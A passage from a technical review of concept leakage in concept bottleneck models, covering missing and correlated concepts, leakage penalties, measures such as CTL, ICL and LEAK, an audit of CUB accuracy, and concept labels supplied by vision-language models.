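The joint model's error varied little with the choice of concept, from 0.44 to 0.50. The lowest error came from a concept whose true value was among the least informative, giving an error of 0.80. Adding the other nine concepts reduced the joint model's error only to 0.42.

Sequential training gave a lower error than the true value for nine of the ten concepts and the same error for the other, although Margeloiu and colleagues describe the sequential models as similar to the true values. The lower errors fit the finding that soft scores leak even without joint training.

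### Which part of the image a concept responds to

Margeloiu and colleagues also made saliency maps of bird photographs, which estimate how much each pixel affects a score. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and those for "leg color" missed the leg with all three saliency methods. This happened in both joint and independent models, so joint training can't be the only reason. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports similar maps, including one in which the bird's eye was particularly important for concepts unrelated to it.

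CUB's labels may explain this. The majority vote gives every bird of a species the same concept labels, so an extractor can get "leg color" right by recognising the species from the bird's head. Its leg-color score is then likely to carry information about the species as a whole.

Margeloiu and colleagues caution that saliency methods may not suit concept bottlenecks. Masking part of the image is a more direct test. Sinha and Zhang describe a 2024 study in which models still predicted a concept after Raman and colleagues masked the region containing it.

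### Missing concepts

When a concept set is incomplete, the task needs information that no unit is supposed to carry. Mahinpei and colleagues generated data with three independent yes-or-no concepts and a task label that is "yes" when at least two are present. Someone who knows only the first two concepts can be certain of the label when they agree, which is half the time, and must otherwise guess, which gives 75% accuracy. A jointly trained CBM with units for only those two concepts exceeded 90%. Each unit predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75, when it should have been 0.5 because the concepts were independent.

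Some developers leave a spare unit for the missing concept. Mahinpei and colleagues conclude that this doesn't work, partly because the spare unit predicted the missing concept with an average AUC of 0.4 ± 0.4 across runs. That average is hard to interpret because an unlabelled unit can represent the absence of a concept as easily as its presence. If it represents the absence, an AUC near 0 is as informative as one near 1. With such a wide spread, many runs were probably close to 0 or 1.

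With the spare unit, the labelled units' AUC for the missing concept fell from about 0.75 to 0.69, compared with 0.65 when all three concepts had labels. The spare unit seems to have removed much of the leakage that the missing concept caused, but not the leakage that occurs even with a complete set of labels.

Havasi and colleagues add a side channel of extra, unnamed binary units, 100 of them for the bird data. The label predictor learns from these units and the true values of the named concepts, so the named scores don't have to carry the missing information. When they left some groups of concepts out of training, the side channel raised accuracy to about the level of a leaky joint model.

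Users can also switch it off. A small network then estimates the extra units from the named concepts alone, and accuracy returns to that of a hard model without a side channel. Comparing predictions with and without the side channel gives an estimate of completeness:

completeness = I(Y; C) / I(Y; C, X)

Here C is the set of named concepts, and the score is 1 when the image adds nothing to them. On CUB, when the score reached 1, adding more concepts still improved predictions made from the concepts' true values. Some true values, such as the colour of a belly that faces away from the camera, help to identify the species but aren't visible in the photograph.

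A side channel carries the information missing from the concepts without explaining it, and researchers disagree about how it affects interventions. Havasi and colleagues found that interventions remained effective, while *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* states that a side channel weakens them. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary when concepts are incomplete.

People can sometimes add the missing concept instead. Mahinpei and colleagues give the example of a shop whose customers buy acidic grapefruit and small apples. The concepts "is grapefruit" and "is apple" don't predict sales, because about half of each kind sells. Replacing them with "is acidic grapefruit" and "is small apple" predicts sales perfectly. They suggest looking for such refinements whenever soft scores predict the task better than hard ones.

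### Concepts that occur together

Correlated concepts make it harder to keep each score separate. Concept whitening removes these correlations during training, but information about other concepts can still leak into a unit. Mahinpei and colleagues tested the method on images of the digits 1 to 6, aligning two units with "is a one" and "is a two". They picked a run that passed the method's own purity checks, then trained a separate network to predict concepts from one unit at a time. This network could identify ones, twos and threes from any unit with over 95% accuracy.

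This happens for two reasons. First, each whitened unit produces a map of activations, but the purity checks reduce that map to a single number. Second, uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. For example, a number equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 has zero correlation with its square, yet it determines the square exactly. The leakage also made the explanation misleading. The task was to detect digits below 4, so being a one and being a two mattered equally, but the final layer gave their units weights of 0.874 and 0.056.

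Correlations between concepts cause a different problem for hard models. Suppose an animal has either fur or scales, and an extractor gives each a probability of 0.5. If the model draws the two values independently, it will report both a quarter of the time and neither another quarter. The label predictor in a soft model can learn what a pair of 0.5s usually means, but in a hard model it receives these impossible combinations. Havasi and colleagues therefore predict concepts one after another, so that a "yes" for fur lowers the probability of scales.

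On CUB, this autoregressive extractor raised the hard model's species accuracy from 79.5% to 81.7%, within a point of the best joint model. The share of birds with all 112 concepts right rose from 68.0% to 81.4%, compared with at most 48.1% for the soft models. Havasi and colleagues attribute the soft models' low concept accuracy to leakage, but leakage can't be the whole explanation, because the soft model with independent training scored only 48.1% even though its extractor never received the species labels. The soft models also trained for 60 passes through the data, compared with 150 for the ordinary hard model and 200 for the autoregressive one.

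Predicting concepts in sequence is slow. On the hospital records, each pass took 173 seconds instead of 27. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that Vandenhirtz and colleagues later avoided this by modelling the correlations between hard concepts in a single distribution.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A property that never varies during training can also leak, because it is impossible to tell from the training data whether a score depends on it. In *GlanceNets*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022) trained models to score the shape, size and rotation of an object that always sat near the same point. They then moved the object and tried to predict, from those scores alone, whether it lay within a certain distance of another point. On a leakage scale where 0% is guessing and 100% is perfect prediction, an ordinary CBM with full concept labels reached 80%, although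 none of its concepts concerned position.

Their own model, GlanceNet, is an autoencoder that stores a typical set of scores for each training class. It rejects an image if the scores are far from all of these or if the decoder reconstructs the image badly. This reduced leakage in the moved-object test to almost nothing. In another test, the researchers trained the models on fours and fives and used the scores to tell whether other digits were odd or even. A CBM leaked about 28% and GlanceNet about 2%. Without the rejection step, GlanceNet leaked around 30%, so its improved concepts alone did not prevent leakage.

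The low figure is partly a result of the scoring. GlanceNet rejected about 85% of the test digits, and the researchers gave rejected images random labels, so a model that rejected everything would have no measured leakage. Rejection is still useful if a person examines the unfamiliar image, but it doesn't address leakage on familiar ones. The researchers present the digit test as a replication of Mahinpei and colleagues' experiment, but that experiment's training data contained no fours or fives. Its extractor was trained and tested on the same kinds of digits, so a check for unfamiliar inputs would probably not have helped.

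### Penalising the extra information

Developers can also penalise leakage directly during training. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* tries to limit how much the concept scores C reveal about the image X, while keeping information about the task label Y. Training aims to maximise:

I(Z; C) + I(C; Y) − β · I(X; C)

Z stands for the internal features from which the model computes its concepts, and β sets the penalty's strength. Two versions of the penalty gave similar results. On CUB, the penalty raised the species accuracy of a soft, jointly trained CBM from 70.8% to about 72.7% and reduced its oracle impurity from 4.7% to 2.0%. The impurity of a hard, independently trained CBM barely changed, from 3.8% to 3.6–3.7%.

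The penalty could not make up for missing concepts. When the researchers removed the half of the concepts that best predicted the species, the soft model's impurity rose to 16.3% without the penalty and about 13.2% with it. On AwA2, the penalty slightly reduced the accuracy of several models.

It is also unclear why the penalty works. Ordinary CBMs held less information about the image than the penalised versions, though the formula is meant to have the opposite effect. The researchers suggest that ordinary CBMs discard useful information along with the noise.

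They conclude that leakage harms the use of concepts far more than their detection. On CUB, the penalty changed average concept accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points but raised species accuracy by up to 4.7 points. Concept accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the scores are useful. But a concept accuracy of about 95.6% means roughly five mistakes per bird across 112 concepts, which could account for some of the misidentified species.

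Leakage doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy either. IntCEM, a model designed to respond well to interventions, had the highest impurity of the unpenalised models and nearly the highest species accuracy. Simulated interventions provide better evidence. As the researchers corrected more concepts, the soft joint model's accuracy dipped, while the penalised models improved steadily.

A narrower penalty targets only the extra information about the task. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that this kind of leakage fell by 30% and the error in the concept scores by 51%. Leakage between concepts also fell, although the penalty didn't target it. Scores for the concept "athletic performance" differed between three of the classes early in training but were nearly the same later.

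### Leakage without concept labels

All these experiments compare a score with the true value of a named concept. A self-discovered concept has no true value until someone names it, so there is nothing to compare its score with. Suppose a unit learned without labels responds to both the red breast and the black back of a male grosbeak. Its information about the back is leakage if a user names the unit "red breast", but part of the concept if the user names it "male grosbeak plumage". A method that always picks the nearest available word can therefore create leakage by choosing a name that is too narrow.

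In their 2023 paper on alignment, Marconato and colleagues define leakage relative to a chosen set of human concepts. They prove that an aligned unit cannot leak, and they dispute the view that soft scores are the underlying cause. A score that depended only on fur could not separate cats from dogs, however finely it varied. The two views are compatible, since soft scores can carry extra information and misalignment determines what that information is.

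Without concept labels, there is no concept loss to discourage a unit from mixing properties. Independent training, one remedy for leakage, is also unavailable because it needs true concept values to train the label predictor. Developers can still convert the units' scores to yes or no, or penalise the total information they carry. These steps limit how much information a unit can carry but don't determine which property it represents.

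## How concept leakage is measured

The true value of a concept can legitimately help with the task. For example, a red breast makes some species more likely. To measure leakage, researchers must therefore compare the information in a predicted score with the information in the true value. Impurity scores make this comparison only for information about other concepts, but several newer measures also cover information about the task.

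### Concepts-task and interconcept leakage

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* defines two scores using mutual information. The first, concepts-task leakage (CTL), takes the predicted scores, the true concept values and the task labels for a set of test inputs. For concept i, it is:

CTLᵢ = max( 0, [ I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y) ] / H(y) )

Here ĉᵢ is the predicted score, cᵢ is the true value and H(y) is the entropy of the task label y. A CTL of 0 means the score provides no more information about the task than the true value does. A CTL of 1 means the score determines the task label even though the true value provides no information about it. The model's overall CTL is the average over its concepts.

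An invented example shows how this works. Suppose half the birds in a set of photographs have a red breast, and half the photographs date from spring and the rest from autumn, independently of the breast. A model scores "red breast" and predicts the season. Its score takes four equally common values:

| Score for "red breast" | True concept value | Season |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | No | Autumn |
| 0.2 | No | Spring |
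| 0.8 | Yes | Autumn |
| 0.9 | Yes | Spring |

Scores above 0.5 count as "yes", so concept accuracy is 100%. The true value provides no information about the season, which has an entropy of one bit. The exact score determines the season, so it provides one bit of information, and CTL is (1 − 0)/1 = 1. If the finer position of the score matches the season only 90% of the time, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, and CTL falls to about 0.53. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 removes the finer position and brings CTL to 0. Concept accuracy is 100% in all three cases.

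CTL compares two totals, so a loss of information can hide a gain. Suppose a bird is a male grosbeak exactly when it has both a red breast and a black back, and each property appears independently in half the photographs. Either property alone provides 0.31 bits of information about the label. If the "red breast" unit responds only to black backs, it also provides 0.31 bits, so its CTL is 0 even though the unit is completely misaligned.

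The second score, interconcept leakage (ICL), compares how much two predicted scores reveal about each other with how much the true concepts do:

ICLᵢⱼ = max( 0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)) )

ICL is 0 when the scores are no more closely related than the true concepts, and 1 when each score determines the other although the true concepts are independent. Suppose the finer position of the red-breast score encodes whether the bird has a black back, instead of the season, and a second unit correctly outputs 0 or 1 for "black back". The two scores share one bit. Their entropies are two bits and one bit, so ICL is 1/√2, or about 0.71. It doesn't reach 1 because half the information in the first score is still about the breast.

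The upper limit of 1 strictly holds only for scores with a finite number of possible values. The entropy of a continuous score depends on its scale and can be negative. The researchers estimate entropy and mutual information from the distances between neighbouring data points, so the results also depend on how accurate these estimates are.

### Predicting the effect of corrections

If a model relies on leaked information, replacing its concept scores with the true values removes that information and can reduce accuracy. CTL and ICL were tested for this reliance with the intervention score. The score is the difference in accuracy between the model's label predictor, when given the true values of all the concepts, and a label predictor trained on true values from the start. It is 0 if the two are equally accurate.

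The first comparison was between pairs of models with nearly identical accuracy. On Shapes3D, two soft CBMs, one with λ = 0.1 and one with λ = 0.01, predicted every concept and task label almost perfectly. The λ = 0.1 model had an intervention score of 0, while the λ = 0.01 model fell 67 percentage points short of the reference. CTL and ICL were clearly higher for the λ = 0.01 model. The oracle impurity score could not separate the two, because calculating it involves training new neural networks and the result varies each time. It was also well above zero for hard CBMs, whereas CTL and ICL were close to zero.

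The researchers then trained soft and logit CBMs with a range of λ values and correlated each leakage score with the intervention score. They used weakly and strongly related versions of the concepts in three synthetic datasets, along with CUB and HAM10K, a set of photographs of skin lesions:

| Dataset | CTL | ICL | Oracle impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic table, weakly related concepts | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
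| Synthetic table, strongly related concepts | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| dSprites (simple shapes), unrelated concepts | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| dSprites, related concepts | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Shapes3D, unrelated concepts | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Shapes3D, related concepts | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| CUB | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| HAM10K | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

CTL predicted the effect of corrections better than oracle impurity in all eight settings, and its correlation was statistically significant in each. ICL's correlation was slightly lower than that of oracle impurity in three settings, although the researchers claim the same advantage for ICL. CTL accounts for only about a quarter of the variation on HAM10K (0.49² ≈ 0.24). The models differed mainly in λ, so the results don't show how well CTL would rank different designs with the same amount of concept supervision.

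CTL and ICL also made it possible to compare causes of leakage. Increasing λ reduced leakage, but only to a minimum above zero. At very high values of λ, some models failed to learn the task or leaked more again. Minimum leakage was higher in logit models than in models that passed on probabilities. Removing concepts from the training set increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.

Another cause of leakage was a label predictor too simple for the task. A linear predictor adds up a separate contribution from each concept, so it may not be able to represent a rule that depends on combinations of concepts. Joint training can compensate by training the extractor to compute part of the rule and store the result in the concept scores. When the researchers changed the tasks so that a linear predictor no longer fitted them, leakage increased in seven of nine comparisons.

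### Information beyond the true concepts

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* instead measures what the predicted scores add for someone who already knows all the true concept values:

leakage = I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

The result is in bits and ranges from 0, if the scores add nothing, to H(y | c), the uncertainty about the task that remains once the true concepts are known. The researchers suggest dividing it by the information that the input itself adds to get a scale from 0 to 1, which would require training another model.

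With this measure, a loss of information about one concept cannot cancel out a gain. If "red breast" is the only concept in the grosbeak example, the misaligned unit adds 0.5 bits, because someone who knows that the breast is red still needs to know about the back to determine the label. But if "black back" is also a concept, the true concept values determine the label, so the measure is 0 for every model. The same is true of any set of concepts that fully determines the task. CTL can still detect leakage in these cases. If the red-breast score reveals both properties, its CTL is (0.81 − 0.31)/0.81, or about 0.62.

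To estimate leakage, the researchers train one classifier to predict the task from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true and predicted concepts together. They subtract the second classifier's average cross-entropy from the first's. In the season example with a 90% match, the first classifier can do no better than chance, so its average cross-entropy is one bit per photograph. The second can give the right season a probability of 0.9 in nine cases out of ten, which brings its average down to 0.47 bits. The estimated leakage is the difference, 0.53 bits.

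This estimate is sensitive to overconfidence. If the second classifier were still right 90% of the time but always gave its answer a probability of 0.9999, its average log loss would be 1.33 bits and the estimate would be −0.33 bits, even though information can't be negative. The researchers adjusted the classifiers' confidence to match their accuracy, but some of their estimates were still negative.

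The measure was tested on synthetic data with controlled amounts of extra information in the concept scores. The estimates generally fell as that information was reduced. Of three kinds of classifier, XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, followed the intended amounts most reliably, while random forests often gave negative values. In a preliminary experiment with jointly trained soft CBMs, also on synthetic data, estimated leakage fell as λ increased. The measure still needs testing on real photographs.

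*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* claims that hard concepts leak, though less than soft ones, whereas the paper that introduced CTL claims that hard CBMs cannot leak. Both can be right, because the conditional formula counts any task information in the concept scores' errors as leakage, even when an independently trained label predictor has not learned to use it.

### Comparing classifiers with few concepts

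The LEAK score of Debole and colleagues avoids estimating mutual information. Its calculation has four steps:

1. Rank the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the task label, starting with the weakest.
2. Train one linear classifier to predict the task from the true value of the first concept, and another from its predicted score.
3. Subtract the first classifier's F1 from the second's.
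4. Repeat with the first two concepts, the first three and so on, until all k are included.

The weakest concepts should be of little use for the task, so a classifier that does well with their predicted scores is probably using leaked information. The formula averages these gaps, treating negative ones as zero:

LEAK = Σ max(gapₗ, 0) / (k · Z)

Here gapₗ is the difference in F1 with the first l concepts. Z is 1 minus the average F1 with true values, which makes the maximum score 1. A score of 0 means the predicted scores never outperformed the true values, and a score of 1 means the predicted scores gave perfect predictions at every step.

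A linear classifier can miss leakage that a more flexible one would find. In the season example, the scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9 correspond to autumn, spring, autumn and spring, so no single threshold separates the seasons. The best one gets 75% right, while guessing gets 50%. If we use accuracy in place of F1 to simplify the arithmetic, LEAK is at most 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, although the score determines the season:

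| Measure | Finer position always gives the season | Right 90% of the time | Rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTL | 1 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Information beyond the true concepts | 1 bit | 0.53 bits | 0 bits |
| LEAK, using accuracy | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |

For CBMs trained on human labels, LEAK was 0.18 on Shapes3D, 0.41 on CelebA and 0.10 on CUB. The CelebA task was to predict a celebrity's recorded gender from 39 other attributes, and the concepts "big lips" and "bald" introduced the most leakage. The classifier performed better with predicted scores than with true values even when it had all 39 concepts, so at least some of the extra information came from outside the listed concepts. Debole and colleagues also used LEAK to compare models trained on AI-supplied labels.

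The ranking is also weak because it relies on a numerical correlation with the task label. Bird species have no natural numerical order, so a ranking for CUB may depend on how researchers number them. According to *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026), *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin, 2025) also scores the contribution of irrelevant concepts.

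### Concepts represented by vectors

Mutual information is harder to estimate when a concept is represented by many numbers. For each concept, a concept embedding model (CEM) produces one vector, or list of numbers, for when the concept is present and another for when it is absent. It mixes the two in proportion to the predicted probability that the concept is present and passes the mixture to the label predictor. Training compares the concept label only with this probability, so the vectors can hold other information.

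Estimates of mutual information have a bias that depends on how many numbers a variable contains. The CEMs in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* represent each concept with a vector of 16 numbers, while the concept's true value is a single yes or no. Subtracting one estimate from the other, as CTL does, would mix leakage with the difference in bias. The paper therefore omits the subtraction and compares the vectors' information about the task, I(ŵᵢ; y)/H(y), between CEMs. This can rank models with vectors of the same length, but it can't show how much of the information is leakage.

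CEMs whose vectors carried more information about the task were more accurate at it, but concept accuracy had no such relationship with task accuracy. Stronger concept supervision made each vector more informative about its own concept, but also about the other concepts. In ordinary CBMs, stronger supervision generally reduced leakage.

The researchers also found a problem they call alignment leakage. During training, a CEM receives random corrections that select the vector for a concept's true state. This can make that vector more informative about the task than the vector for the wrong state, which happened on CUB and the synthetic table but not on the other three datasets. A later correction can then improve the prediction simply by selecting the more informative vector, so good results after corrections don't show that a CEM is free of leakage.

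### Concept accuracy and leakage in multimodal models

*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (March 2026) examined whether concepts that a model predicts more accurately also leak less. The researchers used news articles with photographs from the sports, music, food and technology sections. A language model proposed the concepts, and two other AI models scored the text and images on each one. The researchers treated the sum of the two scores as the concept's true value.

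In a jointly trained news model, the concepts with medium or high accuracy had significantly lower CTL than the least accurate ones. In the season example, by contrast, concept accuracy is perfect even though CTL is 1, because accuracy there depends only on which side of 0.5 a score falls. The news model had to match a continuous target, and a perfect match would leave no room for additional information. Its concepts with high CTL also tended to have high ICL.

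The AI-generated targets also change what CTL measures. An AI model might give food articles slightly higher scores for "athletic performance" than music articles, for no reason a person would recognise. A news model that copied this difference would have a CTL of 0 for the concept, because its scores would contain no more information than the targets.

The researchers made two changes to reduce leakage. First, they replaced the linear label predictor with a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which learns a separate curve for each concept's effect on each class. This change alone accounts for the 51% reduction in concept error and the 30% reduction in CTL mentioned earlier. Second, they added a leakage penalty, a version of CTL that the model can minimise during training. It squares the difference so that losing information is also penalised. The penalty reduced CTL by 73%, from 0.279 to 0.075, but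 barely changed concept error.

With both changes, CTL on the news articles was 0.005, compared with 0.027 for an independently trained model and about 0.38 for two other jointly trained ones. Because the model was trained to minimise CTL, its low score is weaker evidence of low leakage, but it was also the only model that improved consistently when the researchers corrected its concepts. On another news dataset, the independently trained model's CTL rose from 0.028 with a small version of CLIP to 0.922 with a larger one, while its ICL stayed at about 0.005. This difference is hard to explain, so a single CTL value is worth checking with another measure.

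### Where accuracy on CUB comes from

In October 2026, Saralajew and colleagues examined how much of the species accuracy on CUB the named concepts can explain. They compared two sets of labels for the same 112 concepts: the original annotator's judgements about each photograph, and the majority-vote labels that Koh and colleagues assigned to whole species. The two sets agree on only about 82% of image–concept pairs, and on only 84% when the comparison is restricted to the judgements that annotators were most certain about. In nearly two-thirds of the disagreements within this restricted set, the annotator saw a concept that the species label marks as absent.

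The researchers then trained classifiers to identify the species from the annotators' labels alone. The best classifier was right 37.5% of the time, whereas CBMs and CEMs often exceed 70%. The researchers treat 37.5% as a rough reference, not an upper limit, because the labels contain errors and a photograph can show gradations that yes-or-no labels leave out.

To find the source of the additional accuracy, they trained linear probes on each model's concept scores. The table compares these with the model's own species predictions:

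| Model and training labels | Model's own accuracy | Probe on soft scores | Probe on rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, species labels | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| CEM, species labels | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| CBM, photograph labels | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| CEM, photograph labels | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |

The gap between the first two columns, called the bypass gap, estimates how much accuracy comes from information outside the concept scores. For CEMs it was 7.2 points with species labels and 15.3 with photograph labels. Probes on the CEMs' internal vectors recovered nearly all of the missing accuracy, so the vectors evidently held the information that the concept scores lacked. A strict CBM has no path around the concept scores, so its gap of up to 3.6 points probably comes from training the probe and the label predictor differently. Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge this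 possibility, which also makes small gaps in other models hard to interpret.

Rounding barely reduced the probes' accuracy for models trained on species labels. Each species has its own combination of yes-or-no labels, so even rounded scores can identify it. Whether this is leakage depends on which labels we treat as the true values. The species labels already determine the species, so no score can add information about it, and the conditional measure would be 0 for every model. The photograph labels are less informative, so the same scores could show considerable leakage when compared with them.

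Saralajew and colleagues next limited how much of a photograph each concept score could depend on. They used one design throughout, trained it on species labels and probed the scores:

| Area each score can depend on | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

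Much of the information about species therefore came from outside small patches. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers had to change the network to limit the area, and very small patches also make shapes and patterns harder to recognise. Training the 33-pixel model jointly on concepts and species raised the probe's accuracy to 55.0% but lowered concept accuracy to 70.6%.

Even a model limited to small patches could score a concept using the wrong part of the bird. The researchers checked whether each score in the 33-pixel model was highest near the part of the bird that its concept described. With species labels, this was true for 80% of the head concepts they tested but only 18% of the body concepts. This was because the model often used the head to infer the colour or pattern of other parts. With photograph labels, it was true for 59% of the head concepts and 46% of the body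 concepts.

Another test was to blur the relevant body part and measure how far the concept score fell. In the CEM, it fell by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely more than when a random area was blurred, yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. The 33-pixel model's scores fell by 0.437 on a scale from −1 to 1, which was 0.355 more than with a random blur. The models can't be compared directly because their scales differ, but the small difference between the CEM's results for the relevant part and a random area shows that its concept scores depended little on the parts they were supposed to describe.

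### What remains measurable without concept labels

CTL, ICL, LEAK and the conditional measure all require true concept values. Without those values, researchers can still calculate how much information a unit carries about the task, but they can't tell how much it should carry. A unit that carries 0.3 bits of information about a bird's species could be leaking, or it could be accurately detecting a property that distinguishes some species from others.

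Some of the comparisons in the CUB audit don't need concept labels. Comparing a model's predictions with those of a probe on its scores can reveal a path around the bottleneck, and comparing soft scores with rounded ones can reveal a dependence on small differences in the scores. Neither can show whether the information in a score belongs to the concept, because that requires a reference such as the 37.5% accuracy from the annotators' labels.

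*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* suggests taking methods that don't use human concept labels and testing them on datasets that have such labels, with the labelled concepts as the bottleneck. This would show how much a method leaks on those datasets, but it could leak more or less on a new task with other concepts. Measuring leakage on the new task would require concept labels for at least some test inputs.

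## Concept labels supplied by AI models

When an AI model writes the concept labels, every unit in the new model has a name from the start and a training signal tied to that name. Sinha and Zhang therefore classify this approach as supervised concept learning. Whether the units match their names depends on the accuracy of the labels.

### From class names to predictions

A developer who wants to build a bird classifier this way usually takes four steps:

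1. Ask a language model such as GPT-3 to list visual features of each species. For the rose-breasted grosbeak, it might suggest "a red patch on the breast" and "a cone-shaped bill". The lists for all the species form the vocabulary.
2. Use a vision-language model to score or label each training photograph for these concepts.
3. Train a concept layer to reproduce the scores or labels. This layer sits on top of a backbone, a network that someone has already trained to turn images into lists of numbers.
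4. Train a linear label predictor on the concept scores, with a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero so that each species depends on only a few concepts.

Mistakes can enter at the first step, when the concepts are chosen. Debole and colleagues found "a Mohs hardness of 10", a property of minerals, in one published vocabulary for the CUB bird dataset and "a trackpad or mouse" in another. All three vocabularies they checked included sounds, such as "a loud, harsh cry", which a photograph can't show.

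Four widely used methods carry out these steps differently. Label-free CBM, LaBo (short for "language in a bottle") and post-hoc CBM date from 2023. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) introduced the fourth, VLG-CBM (short for "vision-language-guided CBM").

Label-free CBM trains each concept unit so that its scores rise and fall with CLIP's similarity scores across the training images. Before comparing the two sets of scores, it standardises and cubes them, which gives more weight to images that match a phrase unusually well.

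LaBo passes CLIP's similarity scores directly to the label predictor instead of training a concept layer, so it has to run CLIP for every prediction and can't use another backbone.

*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* presents a way to convert an existing network into a concept bottleneck model. Each concept is a direction in the network's internal activity, which developers find by training a linear classifier on examples with and without the concept. The examples can come from a separate dataset with concept labels, such as Broden. appliedAI explains that without labelled examples, developers can give CLIP a prompt such as "stripes" and use its representation of the text as the direction. The network being converted must then also be CLIP, and Debole and colleagues point out that this version is equivalent to LaBo.

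VLG-CBM labels concepts with Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts written descriptions. If the detector draws a box for "red breast" with enough confidence, the label is "yes". The method drops any concept that the detector never finds, and it trains on cropped boxes so that concepts depend less on the background. But it runs the detector only for the concepts listed for the image's class, so a photograph of a crow is checked for a red breast only if that phrase is on the crow's list.

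| Step | Label-free CBM | LaBo | Post-hoc CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Language model | Language model, then an algorithm picks a subset | Labelled concept dataset or a list of phrases | Language model, minus concepts never detected |
| Labels or scores | CLIP similarity | CLIP similarity | Labelled examples or CLIP text directions | Yes or no from Grounding DINO |
| Concept layer | Trained to follow CLIP's scores | None | Fixed directions in an existing network | Trained on the yes-or-no labels |
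| Label predictor | Sparse linear | Linear, with normalised weights | Usually sparse linear | Sparse linear, with about five concepts per class |
| Backbone | Any | CLIP | Any with labelled examples, otherwise CLIP | Any |

### Agreement with human labels

To test the labels separately from the vocabulary, Debole and colleagues gave every method the human-written concept list for each dataset. This ruled out Discover-then-Name, which can't use a preset list. The tasks were predicting recorded gender on CelebA, identifying species on CUB, and detecting a red pill-shaped object on Shapes3D, which had 42 concepts.

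They compared labels from CLIP, Grounding DINO and LLaVA-Phi3, a small vision-language model that answered a yes-or-no question about each concept. Because CLIP gives scores instead of answers, they trained a classifier for each concept to convert its output. Precision is the share of an AI model's "yes" labels that are correct, and recall is the share of the concepts actually present that it labels "yes". The table shows both, averaged over concepts:

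| Labelling model | Shapes3D: precision / recall | CelebA: precision / recall | CUB: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The labels were worst on Shapes3D, although its concepts are as simple as "red floor". Each scene has five of the 42 concepts, so "yes" labels assigned at random would be right about 12% of the time. LLaVA-Phi3 did hardly any better. Debole and colleagues think the models can probably recognise colours and shapes, and suggest that the labels were poor because the computer-rendered scenes differ too much from the models' training images.

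Grounding DINO's results on CUB may overstate its accuracy. The human labels there are the majority votes for each species. If the researchers followed VLG-CBM and searched each image only for the concepts listed for its species, almost any detection would have counted as correct, whether or not the detector had found the right feature.

### Accurate predictions from inaccurate concepts

Debole and colleagues then trained five models on each dataset: label-free CBM, LaBo, VLG-CBM, an ordinary CBM with human labels, and a "naive" CBM with labels from LLaVA-Phi3. They measured task performance, concept prediction, leakage with their LEAK score, DCI disentanglement and oracle impurity. Higher is better for task F1, concept AUC and disentanglement, and lower is better for the other two. The figures are averages over five runs:

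| Dataset and model | Task F1 | Concept AUC | LEAK | Disentanglement | Impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shapes3D** | | | | | |
| Human-labelled CBM | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| Naive CBM | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| LaBo | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| **CelebA** | | | | | |
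| Human-labelled CBM | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Naive CBM | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| LaBo | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| **CUB** | | | | | |
| Human-labelled CBM | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| Naive CBM | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| LaBo | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
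| Label-free CBM | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

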